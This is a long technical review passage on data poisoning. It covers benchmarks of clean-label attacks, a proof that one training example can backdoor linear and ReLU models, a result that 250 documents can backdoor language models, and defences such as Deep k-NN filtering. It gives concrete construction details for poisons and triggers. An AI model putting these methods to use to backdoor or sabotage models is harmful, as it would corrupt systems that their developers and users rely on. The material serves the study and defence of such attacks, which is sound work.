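Published success rates for these attacks are hard to compare because each team chose its own networks, datasets, training settings and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran the main attacks under common conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). A survey of 28 organisations had found that companies feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, and the team wanted to know how far the evidence justified this fear. Team member Tom Goldstein had co-written the papers on feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching, so the benchmark partly tested his own group's earlier work.

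### Rebuilding each attack and changing one condition

The team first recreated each attack's original test as closely as it could, then changed a single condition, such as the victim's network. Most results are averages over 100 trials. For each trial, the team randomly chose one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, a base class and a set of base images. The original papers reported 30 to 50 trials per experiment, always on the same trained networks and mostly with one or two pairs of classes. Even with 100 trials, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between two results near 50% could be due to chance.

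The feature collision baseline used the version of the attack for end-to-end fine-tuning, with 50 poisons, each blended with the target at 30% opacity, against the small AlexNet. It succeeded in 92% of trials. Shafahi and colleagues had reported about 60% with 50 poisons, so the recreated test evidently differed from theirs in some way that helped the attacker. The Convex Polytope baseline used five poisons among 500 images and a head trained on a frozen ResNet-18. The attacker had the advantage of using the victim's own feature extractor, and the attack succeeded in 88% of trials.

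| Change to the baseline | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation and normalisation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation and normalisation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 19% or 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already the baseline) |
| Limit of 8 units (out of 255) per colour value | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
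| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped horizontally | 7% | 40% |

### Augmentation, optimisers and architecture

Neither original paper used data augmentation, although random flips and crops are standard practice. Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are two rules for turning gradients into weight updates, and SGD was the usual choice for image networks at the time. For Convex Polytope with SGD, the 2021 benchmark paper reports 19% in its main text and 12% in its appendix, both steep drops from 88%.

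Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope but not for feature collision, which succeeded slightly more often against SGD than against Adam. Augmentation seems to matter more than the choice of optimiser. The Convex Polytope baseline already used normalisation (rescaling the colour values) and Adam, so augmentation alone accounts for the fall in the attack's success rate from 88% to 37%.

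Test accuracy was also higher with augmentation, rising from 74% to between 82% and 86% for AlexNet and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18. The original attacks had therefore succeeded against networks that few people would choose to deploy. A network trained on shifted and mirrored copies of an image has to give them similar features, which probably makes it less sensitive to a faint pattern that depends on exact pixel positions.

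Some attacks are less affected. Huang and colleagues found that augmentation reduced MetaPoison's success only moderately, even though they had made the poisons without it. They also uploaded a poisoned CIFAR-10 to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that does not show customers its network or training procedure. With 250 poisons among the 50,000 images, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time across 20 trained models.

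Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18 caused the largest single drop, reducing feature collision's success rate from 92% to 4%. This fits the known weakness of last-layer collisions under end-to-end fine-tuning, but provides little evidence about frozen extractors.

### Poisons that no longer looked clean

Some of the supposedly clean poisons were plainly distorted. In one of the paper's examples, the original form of feature collision, which had no hard pixel limit, made a cat unrecognisable. In another, Convex Polytope covered an airplane in heavy noise while keeping to its usual limit of about 25 units per colour value.

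Under a limit of 8 units, feature collision fell to 7% and Convex Polytope only to 80%. That limit leaves little room for a 30% overlay of the target, so much of the 92% baseline probably depended on changes a careful reviewer could have noticed. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that evading an automated filter may sometimes matter more than looking natural, but they kept the 8-unit limit because the attacks were described as hard to see.

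### New tasks and altered targets

The original tests had also reused the pretraining data for the second round of training. When the team pretrained the extractor on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the new task, feature collision's success rate fell to 16%, but Convex Polytope succeeded every time. Transfer learning with new data is therefore not safer in general.

Both attacks depended heavily on the exact target file. Mirroring the target at test time cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and of Convex Polytope to 40%. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (Chen, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difficulty with natural variation. Gradient matching aimed at known photographs of a bird species succeeded on 39.06% of other photographs of that species.

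The benchmark paper has weaker support for its claim that success changes dramatically with the pair of classes. Feature collision scored 80% on its original pair, where the goal is to have an airplane labelled as a frog, and 92% on random pairs. For Convex Polytope the figures were 83% and 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the budget

Researchers usually describe an attacker's budget as the percentage of training images the attacker can alter. To test whether this makes experiments comparable, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisons from 5 to 500. With each attack in its own baseline setting, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The size of the dataset therefore determined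 which attack appeared stronger.

Convex Polytope probably declined partly because its victim trained only the head, which has 512 features per image and therefore much less freedom to fit 50,000 images than to fit 500. The larger dataset also has many more clean images of the target's class near the target.

In some settings, the number of poisons is a more useful measure than their percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents planted a trigger backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, so the poisons' share of the training data fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the attack did not weaken. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size tested.

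For image classifiers with frozen extractors, the number of poisons is not enough to judge whether an attack will succeed either. In the benchmark's common setting, 250 feature-collision poisons succeeded in 93% of trials with a training set of 2,500 images and in 14% with 25,000. Neither the number of poisons nor their percentage of the training set shows how many clean images compete with them near the target, or whether the head has enough weights to fit them.

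### The scores on frozen extractors

In the benchmark itself, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. The attacker may poison 25 of them, changing each colour value by at most 8 units, and receives the weights of one ResNet-18. The victim uses that same network in white-box tests and a VGG11 or MobileNetV2 in black-box tests.

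In the white-box test, Bullseye Polytope scored 85%, compared with 33% for Convex Polytope and 22% for feature collision. The appendix also gives lower figures for the last two, 24% and 16%. In the black-box test, all three scored between 7% and 8.5%. Two trigger backdoors scored 10% or less in both tests.

The team then increased the budget, or number of poison images, for feature collision. These images all come from the base class, which has only 250 images in this dataset.

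| Poisons | Share of the base class | White-box success | Black-box success | White-box success if the dataset grows to keep poisons at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 22% | 7% | 22% |
| 50 | 20% | 23% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 59% | 5% | 23% |
| 250 | 100% | 93% | 17% | 14% |

To reach 93%, the attacker had to alter every training image of the base class, far more than an outsider who contributes a few pictures could alter. Designing the poisons on several networks at once made them work better on other networks. With 250 poisons, this raised feature collision's black-box score from 17% to 69% but lowered its white-box score to 79%.

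TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs with 500 training images each. The team pretrained on half of the classes and trained the new head on the other half, with 250 poisons. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 100% of white-box trials but only 10.5% of black-box trials. Feature collision scored 49% and 2%, and Convex Polytope 14% and 1%. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues' online leaderboard lists feature collision's black-box score as 32%, but the paper's main text and appendix both give 2%.

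These black-box scores are much lower than the 42.5% that Aghakhani and colleagues reported for Bullseye Polytope with five poisons. Their attacker had 18 substitute networks and a perturbation limit of about 25 units, while the benchmark's attacker had one network and a limit of 8 units. The two results suggest that an attacker without the victim's extractor needs a varied set of substitutes.

*SAGE*, published in 2026, reran white-box attacks with the benchmark's procedure and got similar results. It used 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 20 trials per setting. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% of trials at a limit of 8 units, 25% at 16 units and 35% at 22 units. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials.

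### How many images one source can contribute

To judge whether an attacker could place this many poisons, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied 8.3 images on average, ranging from 5 for "frog" to 14 for "dog". They therefore considered 25 poisons in a class of 250 images a large budget. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the whole dataset.

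This hinders attacks that need dozens or hundreds of poisons much more than an attack that needs a single image. An established website that already supplies several results would have more than enough. The team counted existing images and did not plant any, so the study does not measure how easily a newcomer could get one picture into the first 100 results. It also does not cover datasets that a company builds from its customers' uploads, where search rankings play no part.

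### What the benchmark implies for one-image attacks

None of the benchmark's tests used a single poison. In the feature-collision baseline, the attacker had 50 poisons and the victim retrained every layer, so the attack's sharp drop in success does not contradict the 1,099 successes of 2018, when the victim trained only the head. The smallest test on a frozen extractor used five poisons among 500 images, and feature collision succeeded about 2% of the time, roughly the rate expected without poison. Clean heads on the same extractor, trained on 2,500 images, misclassify about 20% of test images, which averages a little over 2% for each of the nine wrong classes.

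The images probably explain more than the head does about why five poisons did almost nothing and one always worked. The head should have had enough features to fit all 500 images. A CIFAR-10 picture has only six colour values for each feature the attacker has to match, while a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has about 130 for each of Inception v3's 2,048 features, which makes a close and invisible match much easier. The benchmark also used flips and crops, and a poison that matches the target's features in its original form may not match them when flipped.

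Some of the benchmark's criticisms apply to the 2018 experiment on dogs and fish. Shafahi and colleagues took their training photographs from ImageNet, so the task was not really new to Inception v3. They used no augmentation and tested each poison only on the exact target file. The criticism about distorted images does not apply, because the attack still succeeded every time when colour values could change by at most 2 units.

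An appendix to MetaPoison comes closest to a retest. Huang and colleagues added one poisoned dog image to the dog-or-fish dataset and retrained only the last layer of a small convolutional network. The attack worked for all ten target fish they tried. However, the network's validation accuracy was 82% both before and after poisoning, compared with 99.5% for the 2018 classifier, so it might have misclassified one or two of the ten fish without the poison. The sample is also small, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time.

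The experiment shows that the one-image result does not depend on Inception v3 or on feature collision. But Huang and Goldstein belonged to both teams, and the dataset was the same. There still seems to be no independent retest with large photographs, augmentation and an extractor pretrained on other data.

### Which target images are easiest to attack

Xu and colleagues' gradient-matching tests showed how much an attack's success depends on its target. They also compared targets in the benchmark's frozen-extractor setting. They trained 100 clean classifiers from different random starting weights and recorded each one's confidence in the correct label for every test image over 40 passes through the training data. They then attacked the 50 images with the highest average confidence and the 50 with the lowest, excluding any image that a clean classifier still got wrong at the end of training.

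With about 25 poisons, feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-scoring images and 28.4% of the low-scoring ones, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. The choice of target therefore affected feature collision's success rate more than many of the changes to its training settings did. An attacker who can choose among several targets could use the same scores to pick an easy one without running any attacks.

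A clean network's final confidence is a poor substitute for its behaviour during training when predicting which images are vulnerable. In one test of gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images, both of which the finished clean networks classified with average confidence above 99.8%. Attacks succeeded on 46.8% of the images that the networks had classified correctly almost throughout training and on 90.5% of those they had misclassified more often.

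The gap between hard and easy targets was also larger when the attacker had fewer poisons. For pictures of dogs, gradient matching with 1% of the training set poisoned succeeded on 96.3% of the hard targets and 98.8% of the easy ones. At 0.1%, or 50 images, it succeeded on 26.3% of the hard targets and 66.2% of the easy ones. If this trend continues down to one image, the choice of target could largely decide whether the attack works, but Xu and colleagues did not test a single poisoned image.

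Their second measure depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. It is the smallest single step along a gradient that makes a clean network give the target that label. Calculating it for all nine wrong labels of a CIFAR-10 image takes 1.3 seconds and requires only the network's weights. It helped rank targets that could not be separated by the training-history score. But on TinyImageNet, the training-history score did not reliably predict which targets were vulnerable, and in some tests the supposedly hard images were easier to poison than the supposedly easy ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned too little from 500 images per class for their training history to be informative.

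In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define a target's robustness as the smallest number of training labels that someone must change before a linear classifier can fit all the labels and also misclassify the target. Finding this number exactly is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it efficiently for every large dataset, so their software calculates lower and upper bounds. In a dataset of handwritten digits, they found a zero that a linear classifier could label as a four after changes to two of several thousand training labels.

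Their measure shows how exposed some targets are, but an attacker who must keep labels clean cannot make those changes directly. The measure is also uninformative when the head has more features than there are training images. Some linear classifier can then usually fit every clean label and still misclassify the target, so the robustness is zero before any poisoning. The definition does not consider whether training would choose that classifier.

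## A proof that one training example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier

Almost all the evidence for single-image attacks comes from experiments on particular networks and photographs. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (first released in August 2025 and since revised), Peinemann and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, one training example is enough to plant a trigger backdoor in a linear classifier.

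Unlike the image attackers of 2017 and 2018, who targeted one chosen photograph, the attacker in Peinemann and colleagues' proof aims to change the classification of any input that carries the trigger. This attacker also has more freedom, choosing the poison's label as well as its content. The proof does not limit how odd the poison may look, and Peinemann and colleagues leave evading detection to future work.

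### A long vector in a random direction

The classifier in the theorem takes a vector x of d numbers and scores it as w · x, with no constant added. The attacker draws d random numbers from a normal distribution, scales the resulting vector to a chosen length r, and labels it with the class that triggered inputs should receive.

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen beforehand. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The clean examples therefore do little to determine the weights along the poison's direction (as with the low-variance directions in the 2017 attack), and training can use that direction to fit the poison.

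If the clean data are exactly perpendicular to the poison, the trained weights split into a part that handles the clean data and a part that points along the poison. To give a poison of length r a score of 1, the second part needs a length of only 1/r, so a longer poison needs a smaller addition to the weights. This addition has no effect on clean inputs, and Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned and clean classifiers agree on all of them in this special case.

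At test time, the attacker multiplies the poison vector by B and adds the result to an input, where B is the largest absolute score the classifier gives to any clean input. Suppose B is 3, a clean input scores −2.4, and the poison vector scores 1. Adding three times the poison vector raises the input's score by 3 to 0.6, which is on the attacker's side of the boundary. No clean input scores below −B, so the same pattern works on all of them.

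### How long the poison must be

Real data are not exactly perpendicular to the poison, so the clean examples can resist it. The theorem guarantees success, with high probability, if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here r is the length of the poison vector, n is the number of training examples, and R is the length of the longest clean example. The cosine between the poison and each clean example must lie between −τ and τ, which limits how much the poison overlaps with the clean data. C sets how much training errors count compared with the penalty on large weights.

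The proof concerns a support vector machine, which minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w · x))

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class. An example adds nothing to the sum once its score is on the correct side by at least 1.

Suppose training has finished but the poison's score is still below 1. Moving the weights in the poison's direction would then reduce the loss on the poison at a rate of Cr². It would increase the loss on the clean examples at a rate of at most CnτRr, and the penalty on large weights at a rate of less than 1. If Cr² is greater than CnτRr + 1, this move would reduce the total loss, so training cannot have finished. The poison's score must therefore be at least 1 when training finishes. Solving the inequality for r gives the condition above.

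As an illustration, take 1,000 training examples in 2,048 dimensions, with R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1. The condition becomes

r > ½(100 + √(10,000 + 4)) ≈ 100.01

The poison must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean example. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction has a more than 99% chance of having cosines between −0.1 and 0.1 with all 1,000 examples, so τ = 0.1 is a safe assumption. The attacker cannot assume a much smaller τ, because at τ = 0.05 some of the 1,000 cosines would almost certainly fall outside the range.

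This figure covers the worst case, in which every clean example has the maximum length and overlap and counteracts the poison. If the overlaps had their typical size of 0.02 and random signs, most would cancel. The term nτR would shrink from 100 to about 0.7, and a poison of length 1.4 would be enough.

The trigger is longer still, because it consists of B copies of the poison. In the illustration, a B of 3 would require a trigger 300 times as long as any clean example. Using a longer training poison does not reduce the required trigger length. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study of backdoors in linear classifiers, shows that as the training trigger grows without limit, the trained classifier approaches the one trained on clean data. A very long poison needs only a tiny component in the weights, so a trigger of ordinary size would have almost no effect. Peinemann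 and colleagues avoid this problem by making the test-time trigger grow with the poison.

### Earlier proofs and what their attackers knew

The idea that one bad contribution can control a linear calculation is older. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers training spread over many computers, each of which sends a proposed update. It proves that no rule that combines the updates linearly can tolerate a single malicious computer. For example, if the rule averages updates from ten computers, an attacker who controls one and knows the other nine updates can send ten times the desired result minus the sum of those nine, which makes the average equal the desired result.

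Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, applied the same reasoning to training data. For linear regression, which predicts a number, one poisoned example can make training end at any weights the attacker chooses. The attacker computes the gradients of all the clean examples at the desired weights and adds them up to get a vector G. The poisoned example has the input −G and a label 1 below the score that the desired weights give it. Its gradient at those weights is then −G, so the total gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, the desired weights minimise it.

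The proof for linear regression is sound. Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but the formula for the poison does not always produce the required gradient. With labels limited to 0 and 1, an example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it, so for some choices of weights no single example has a large enough gradient.

An attacker who uses this method must know the honest data, or at least the sum of their gradients. Peinemann and colleagues instead assume an attacker who knows the type of model, the training algorithm and the four numbers n, R, C and B, but no individual training example. With this more limited knowledge, the attacker gains a backdoor rather than full control of the weights. The experiments in the first version of their work relied on more information, because the team used the data to calculate the direction in which the dataset varied least and pointed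 the poison that way. The revised version draws the direction at random.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and six other datasets

For CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, vehicles and animals, and added one poison to the 50,000 training images. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers from scratch. (Each hidden layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero.) The poisoned networks gave the attacker's label to every test image that carried the pattern. Across the datasets, accuracy on clean inputs fell only modestly, if at all.

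The poison was no longer than the longest clean image, and the pattern added at test time was about four times that length. The linear theorem does not strictly apply to this network, but its formula shows how conservative such bounds are. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each and a 99% chance of success, the formula would require a poison roughly 4,700 times as long as the longest image.

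A short poison can still be conspicuous. A random direction in pixel space looks like static, and a person checking the dataset would see neither a vehicle nor an animal. The trigger is even more conspicuous. Adding a pattern of length 4R to an image of length at most R produces an input of length at least 3R. CIFAR-10 contains some very bright pictures, so R is probably not far below the length of an all-white image, which is the maximum for ordinary pixel values. If so, the attacker could not save most patched inputs as image files without clipping them, and the experiment demonstrates a backdoor for unrestricted numerical inputs but not for photographs.

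The other datasets were handwritten digits and five tables of measurements. The tables had between 8 and 57 columns, too few for a random direction to be reliably close to perpendicular to the data. One poison was still enough to plant the backdoor. However, Peinemann and colleagues list only CIFAR-10 and two of the tables as cases where the poison's length stayed within that of the clean data. On the two tables where the model predicts a number rather than a class, the attack also depended on how well the attacker could tune the pattern, and it was less accurate when the attacker couldn't see the trained model's predictions.

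The first version gives figures for two linear classifiers, with the poison in the direction of least variation. Poisoning lowered clean accuracy from 82.9% to 81.8% on a spam dataset and from 92.5% to 92.4% on a dataset of phishing websites. Both poisoned classifiers gave the attacker's label to all patched inputs. The unpoisoned spam classifier also gave that label to 18.3% of them on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 36.7 points. These numbers fit one run near 92% and four near zero, which would mean that in one run the pattern caused most patched inputs to be misclassified without any poisoning. In the phishing test, the unpoisoned rate was only 0.02%, so the backdoor clearly came from the training example.

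Peinemann and colleagues also bound the harm to clean performance when the data are not perpendicular to the poison. The expected error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. For n = 1,000 examples, the factor is about 1.001. The bound guarantees low error on clean data only if the victim's training method achieves low error on the mixture, which the bound does not establish.

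### ReLU networks and feature learning

The second half of the theory extends the result to ReLU networks without bias terms. The proof follows the network's prediction for the poison during training. While this prediction is too low, a poison with a large enough norm pulls it up more strongly than all the clean examples together can pull it down, so the network must eventually fit the poison.

The trigger works for a reason similar to the one in the linear case. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output. If the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poison to an input, the poison's contribution outweighs the original input's.

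The theorem requires very wide layers whose weights start as random numbers and stay close to those values throughout training. Researchers call this lazy training, because the network's features hardly change. The weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet have moved far from their random starting values, so the theorem does not cover fine-tuning such a network end to end.

Lazy training may also understate the danger of trigger backdoors. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be to work when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. They drew the data from two bell-shaped clouds of points and used a model that is either linear or has one additional feature that can adapt to the data. In the linear case, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisons needs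 a trigger ten times as strong. With the adaptable feature, the exponent is −1/4, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong.

For one poison among n examples, π is about 1/n, and the linear law gives a strength proportional to √n. The worst-case condition of Peinemann and colleagues requires a strength roughly proportional to n. The √n figure is an extrapolation, because Seddik and Seddik analyse a cluster of poisoned points in unlimited data, and a single example may behave differently. It agrees with the finding that real data need far shorter poisons than the worst case.

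Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, once in the lazy regime and once with features that could change. A weaker trigger was enough for the networks that learned features, at every poison fraction tested. Freezing the extractor therefore seems to make trigger backdoors harder to plant, although it makes feature collisions easier.

### From a feature vector back to a picture

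A head on a frozen extractor is a linear model, so the theorem would apply to it almost unchanged if an attacker could insert any vector directly into the victim's feature data. But an outside attacker supplies an image, which the extractor converts into the vector the head receives.

The way the networks work suggests that, for many extractors, no picture could produce the vector in the proof, though Peinemann and colleagues did not test this. Inception v3 computes its 2,048 features by averaging the outputs of units that cannot go below zero, so none of its features is negative. A random direction has about 1,024 negative entries. The attacker could draw only positive numbers instead, but then the poison would no longer be nearly perpendicular to the clean data. Two random vectors drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.64, and with τ at that level, the illustration would require a poison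 640 times as long as the longest clean example.

The trigger poses a similar problem. In the proof, the trigger is the same vector added to every input, but an attacker with a camera or an image editor changes pixels. Because the extractor is nonlinear, the same pixel change shifts the features of different pictures by different amounts.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a related problem that arises when the victim trains a whole network. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer adjustable values than a typical network has weights, so there may be no image that reproduces the desired gradient. This is less of a problem when the victim trains only a head, because the head's 2,048 weights are fewer than the image's colour values. The harder requirement is that the image also look natural.

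The nearest direct test is in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, where the attacker used 1,500 poisons to lower overall accuracy. In the transfer-learning experiments, the victim trained a head on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Before the attack, the head classified 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

| What the attacker added | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
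|---|---|
| Feature vectors, inserted directly | 43.0 |
| Images with no limit on their pixel values | 39.4 |
| Images optimised to stay close to clean ones | 4.4 |
| Images from a decoder that turns features into pictures | 5.1 |
| Images made by feature matching, strong penalty on pixel changes | 21.5 |
| Images made by feature matching, weaker penalty | 33.5 |

Feature matching adapts the 2018 collision algorithm to aim for a chosen feature vector instead of a target photograph. Its images did at least half as much damage as the vectors themselves, but about a tenth of the images had abnormally large pixel values. In a companion test on a ResNet-18, the poisoned feature vectors were only slightly larger than ordinary ones, but the best feature-matched images lowered accuracy by just 14 points, compared with 37 for the vectors themselves. A vector's direction, as well as its length, can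 therefore make it hard to match with an image.

The same tests suggest that an attacker limited to a single poison would have an even harder time, because each poison had to be more extreme when there were fewer of them. Without limits on the pixels, the poisoned images for the ResNet-18 were about 5 times larger in magnitude than clean ones when there were 50,000 of them, and about 100 times larger when there were 1,500.

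The one-poison attacker has more freedom in planting a backdoor than in lowering overall accuracy, which required particular feature vectors. The backdoor can use any direction that the clean data leave mostly unused. An attacker could therefore search for a picture whose features already point in an unusual direction, instead of drawing a direction at random and looking for a picture to match. The proof also doesn't require a false label, so a photograph of a dog with suitable features could be labelled "dog". No one seems to have tested whether such a photograph exists for a common extractor, or whether its features could be extreme enough.

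Some systems scale every feature vector to the same length before training the head. With r and R both equal to 1, the theorem's condition becomes nτ + 1/C < 1. For 1,000 images, τ would have to be below 0.001, about a twentieth of the typical cosine in 2,048 dimensions, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the attack works. Hoang similarly notes that bounding the allowed feature vectors prevents one poison from setting the weights to arbitrary values. Scaling may still not stop the attack in practice, because on CIFAR-10 a poison no longer than the longest clean image was enough. It also does not cancel a trigger already in the features, because dividing a vector by its length changes the size of its score but not the sign, and a head without a constant uses only the sign to decide the class.

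## Defences that look for the poisoned image

A victim who suspects poisoning can search the training set before training on it. In the attack on the dog-or-fish classifier, that means finding one picture among 1,801. The victim can examine the pictures or the features the extractor computes for them. In feature space, the poison is an image labelled "dog" that lies among the fish.

### What professional annotators missed

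In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can find poisoned images. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each with a different attack, and recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. Three different annotators checked each dataset. They saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

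The annotators caught 91.67% of the poisons when the attack changed only the labels, and about 89% when it changed both images and labels. When the attack altered the images but kept the labels, they caught less than 14%, compared with the 10% they would have caught by flagging a tenth of the images at random. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At these rates, a person checking the dog-or-fish dataset would flag about 164 clean images and have less than a 14% chance of flagging the poison.

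The study did not include feature collision. All five of its attacks that left the labels unchanged were trigger backdoors. It also used tiny CIFAR-10 images, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of image resolution to future work. Still, people would probably do no better with the 2018 dog photographs, because feature collision changed colour values by no more than 2 units, while one of the backdoors in the study changed them by up to 16.

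### Comparing each image with its neighbours

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed a filter that compares images by their features instead of their appearance. For each training image, the filter finds its k nearest neighbours (k-NN), which are the k other training images closest to it in feature space, and counts their labels. If the image's own label is not the most common one among them, the filter removes the image. The victim then trains on the remaining images.

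Suppose k is 5. The target fish is not in the training set, but similar fish are. The poison's five nearest neighbours might be four fish and one dog, so its label, "dog", is in the minority and the filter removes it. The filter keeps an ordinary photograph of a dog whose five nearest neighbours are all dogs. But it would wrongly remove a correctly labelled photograph of a swimming dog if three of its five nearest neighbours were fish.

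The filter relies on the same closeness that makes the attack work. Let δ again be the distance between poison and target, D the distance from the target to the nearest training fish, and E the distance from the target to the nearest clean dog. The poison is then at most D + δ from that fish and at least E − δ from every clean dog. Its nearest neighbour must be a fish if

D + δ < E − δ

With D = 10, E = 16 and δ = 2, the nearest fish is at most 12 units away and the nearest dog at least 14, so even a filter with k = 1 removes the poison. With δ = 4, the nearest fish could be as far as 14 units away and the nearest dog as close as 12, so the filter might miss the poison. But a larger δ also makes the attack less certain to succeed.

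### Tests with fifty poisons and with five

Peri and colleagues first tested the filter on the version of feature collision meant for end-to-end fine-tuning. They made 16 sets of 50 blended poisons and added each set to CIFAR-10, using only sets that succeeded without a defence. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded.

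They also tested Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons. They used 102 sets of five poisons, each set in a dataset of 500 images, with k set to 50. The table combines the results for eight network architectures and includes three simpler filters. One removes the images furthest from the average features of their class. Another, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around most of each class and removes the images outside it. The third removes images at random.

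| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed | Clean images lost | Attacks stopped | Convex Polytope: poisons removed | Clean images lost | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance to class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
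| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10% | 33.2% |

The distance filter removed about 50 images per class in the first test and about five in the second, which equalled the number of poisons in each set. A real victim would not know that number. The filter also depends on the poison being unusually far from its class. A collision poison is about as far from the centre of the dog class as the target fish is, but some odd photographs of dogs may be further away.

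Neither filter seems well suited to the 2017 influence attack, whose poisoned image does not have to be near the target. The image that Koh and Liang used against 30 dog photographs ended up only slightly further from the centre of its class than the average fish image.

### How many neighbours to compare

The choice of k matters because poisons aimed at the same target are also neighbours of one another, so each of n poisons may have n − 1 neighbours that share its label. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a k larger than 2n, which prevents the poisons from forming a majority. They found that a neighbourhood of this size usually contains only two classes, so the target's class is the most common.

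A victim does not know n. In experiments with five poisons and 50 images per class, the filter came close to its best performance at k = 10 and stopped every attack once k exceeded 50. Test accuracy fell slightly when k was more than twice the class size and sharply when it was more than four times, because the neighbourhoods then included too many images of other classes. The paper recommends setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class.

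That advice comes from a dataset with ten classes, and it can fail badly with two. The poisoned dog-or-fish dataset has 901 images labelled "dog" and 900 labelled "fish". At k = 1,800, every image has all the others as neighbours, so each fish has 901 neighbours labelled "dog" and 899 labelled "fish", and the filter would delete every fish. A victim worried about one poison can use a much smaller k. The rule gives k = 3, and a lone poison has no other poisons near it to share its label.

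The filter also weakens when the target's class is small, because there may be too few images from that class around the poison. In the tests, the filter weakened when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Duplicating images in the target's class until the classes were equal in size restored nearly perfect protection.

### Stronger attacks and targets without a class

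Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against their own attack, Bullseye Polytope, which centres the poisons on the target. The victims trained heads on frozen extractors with 500 images. With five poisons and k = 1, the filter cut the success rate of Convex Polytope from 37.25% to 6.75%, but that of Bullseye Polytope only from 42.5% to 20.5%. Raising k to 10 stopped Bullseye Polytope with five poisons. With ten, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time at k = 10, and the filter needed k = 22 to reduce that to 0.25%. The filter removed about 26 images with five poisons and 31 with ten, so it discarded roughly 21 clean images in both cases.

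The filter missed most of the poisons when they outnumbered the training images of the target's class. It also worked poorly when the target belonged to none of the classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to have each of ten flower photographs classified as a ship. At k = 50 the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, and stopping it required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. Guo and Liu's black card would probably pose the same problem.

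*SAGE* reports that in a 2026 retest, Deep k-NN found on average only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision poisons, depending on how far the attacker could change each colour value. The attack's success rate still fell from between 15% and 35% to 10% or less. A likely explanation is that most of these poisons never got close to the target and stayed among images of their own class, where the filter would not remove them and they did little harm. The filter found more poisons when larger changes were allowed, which fits this explanation.

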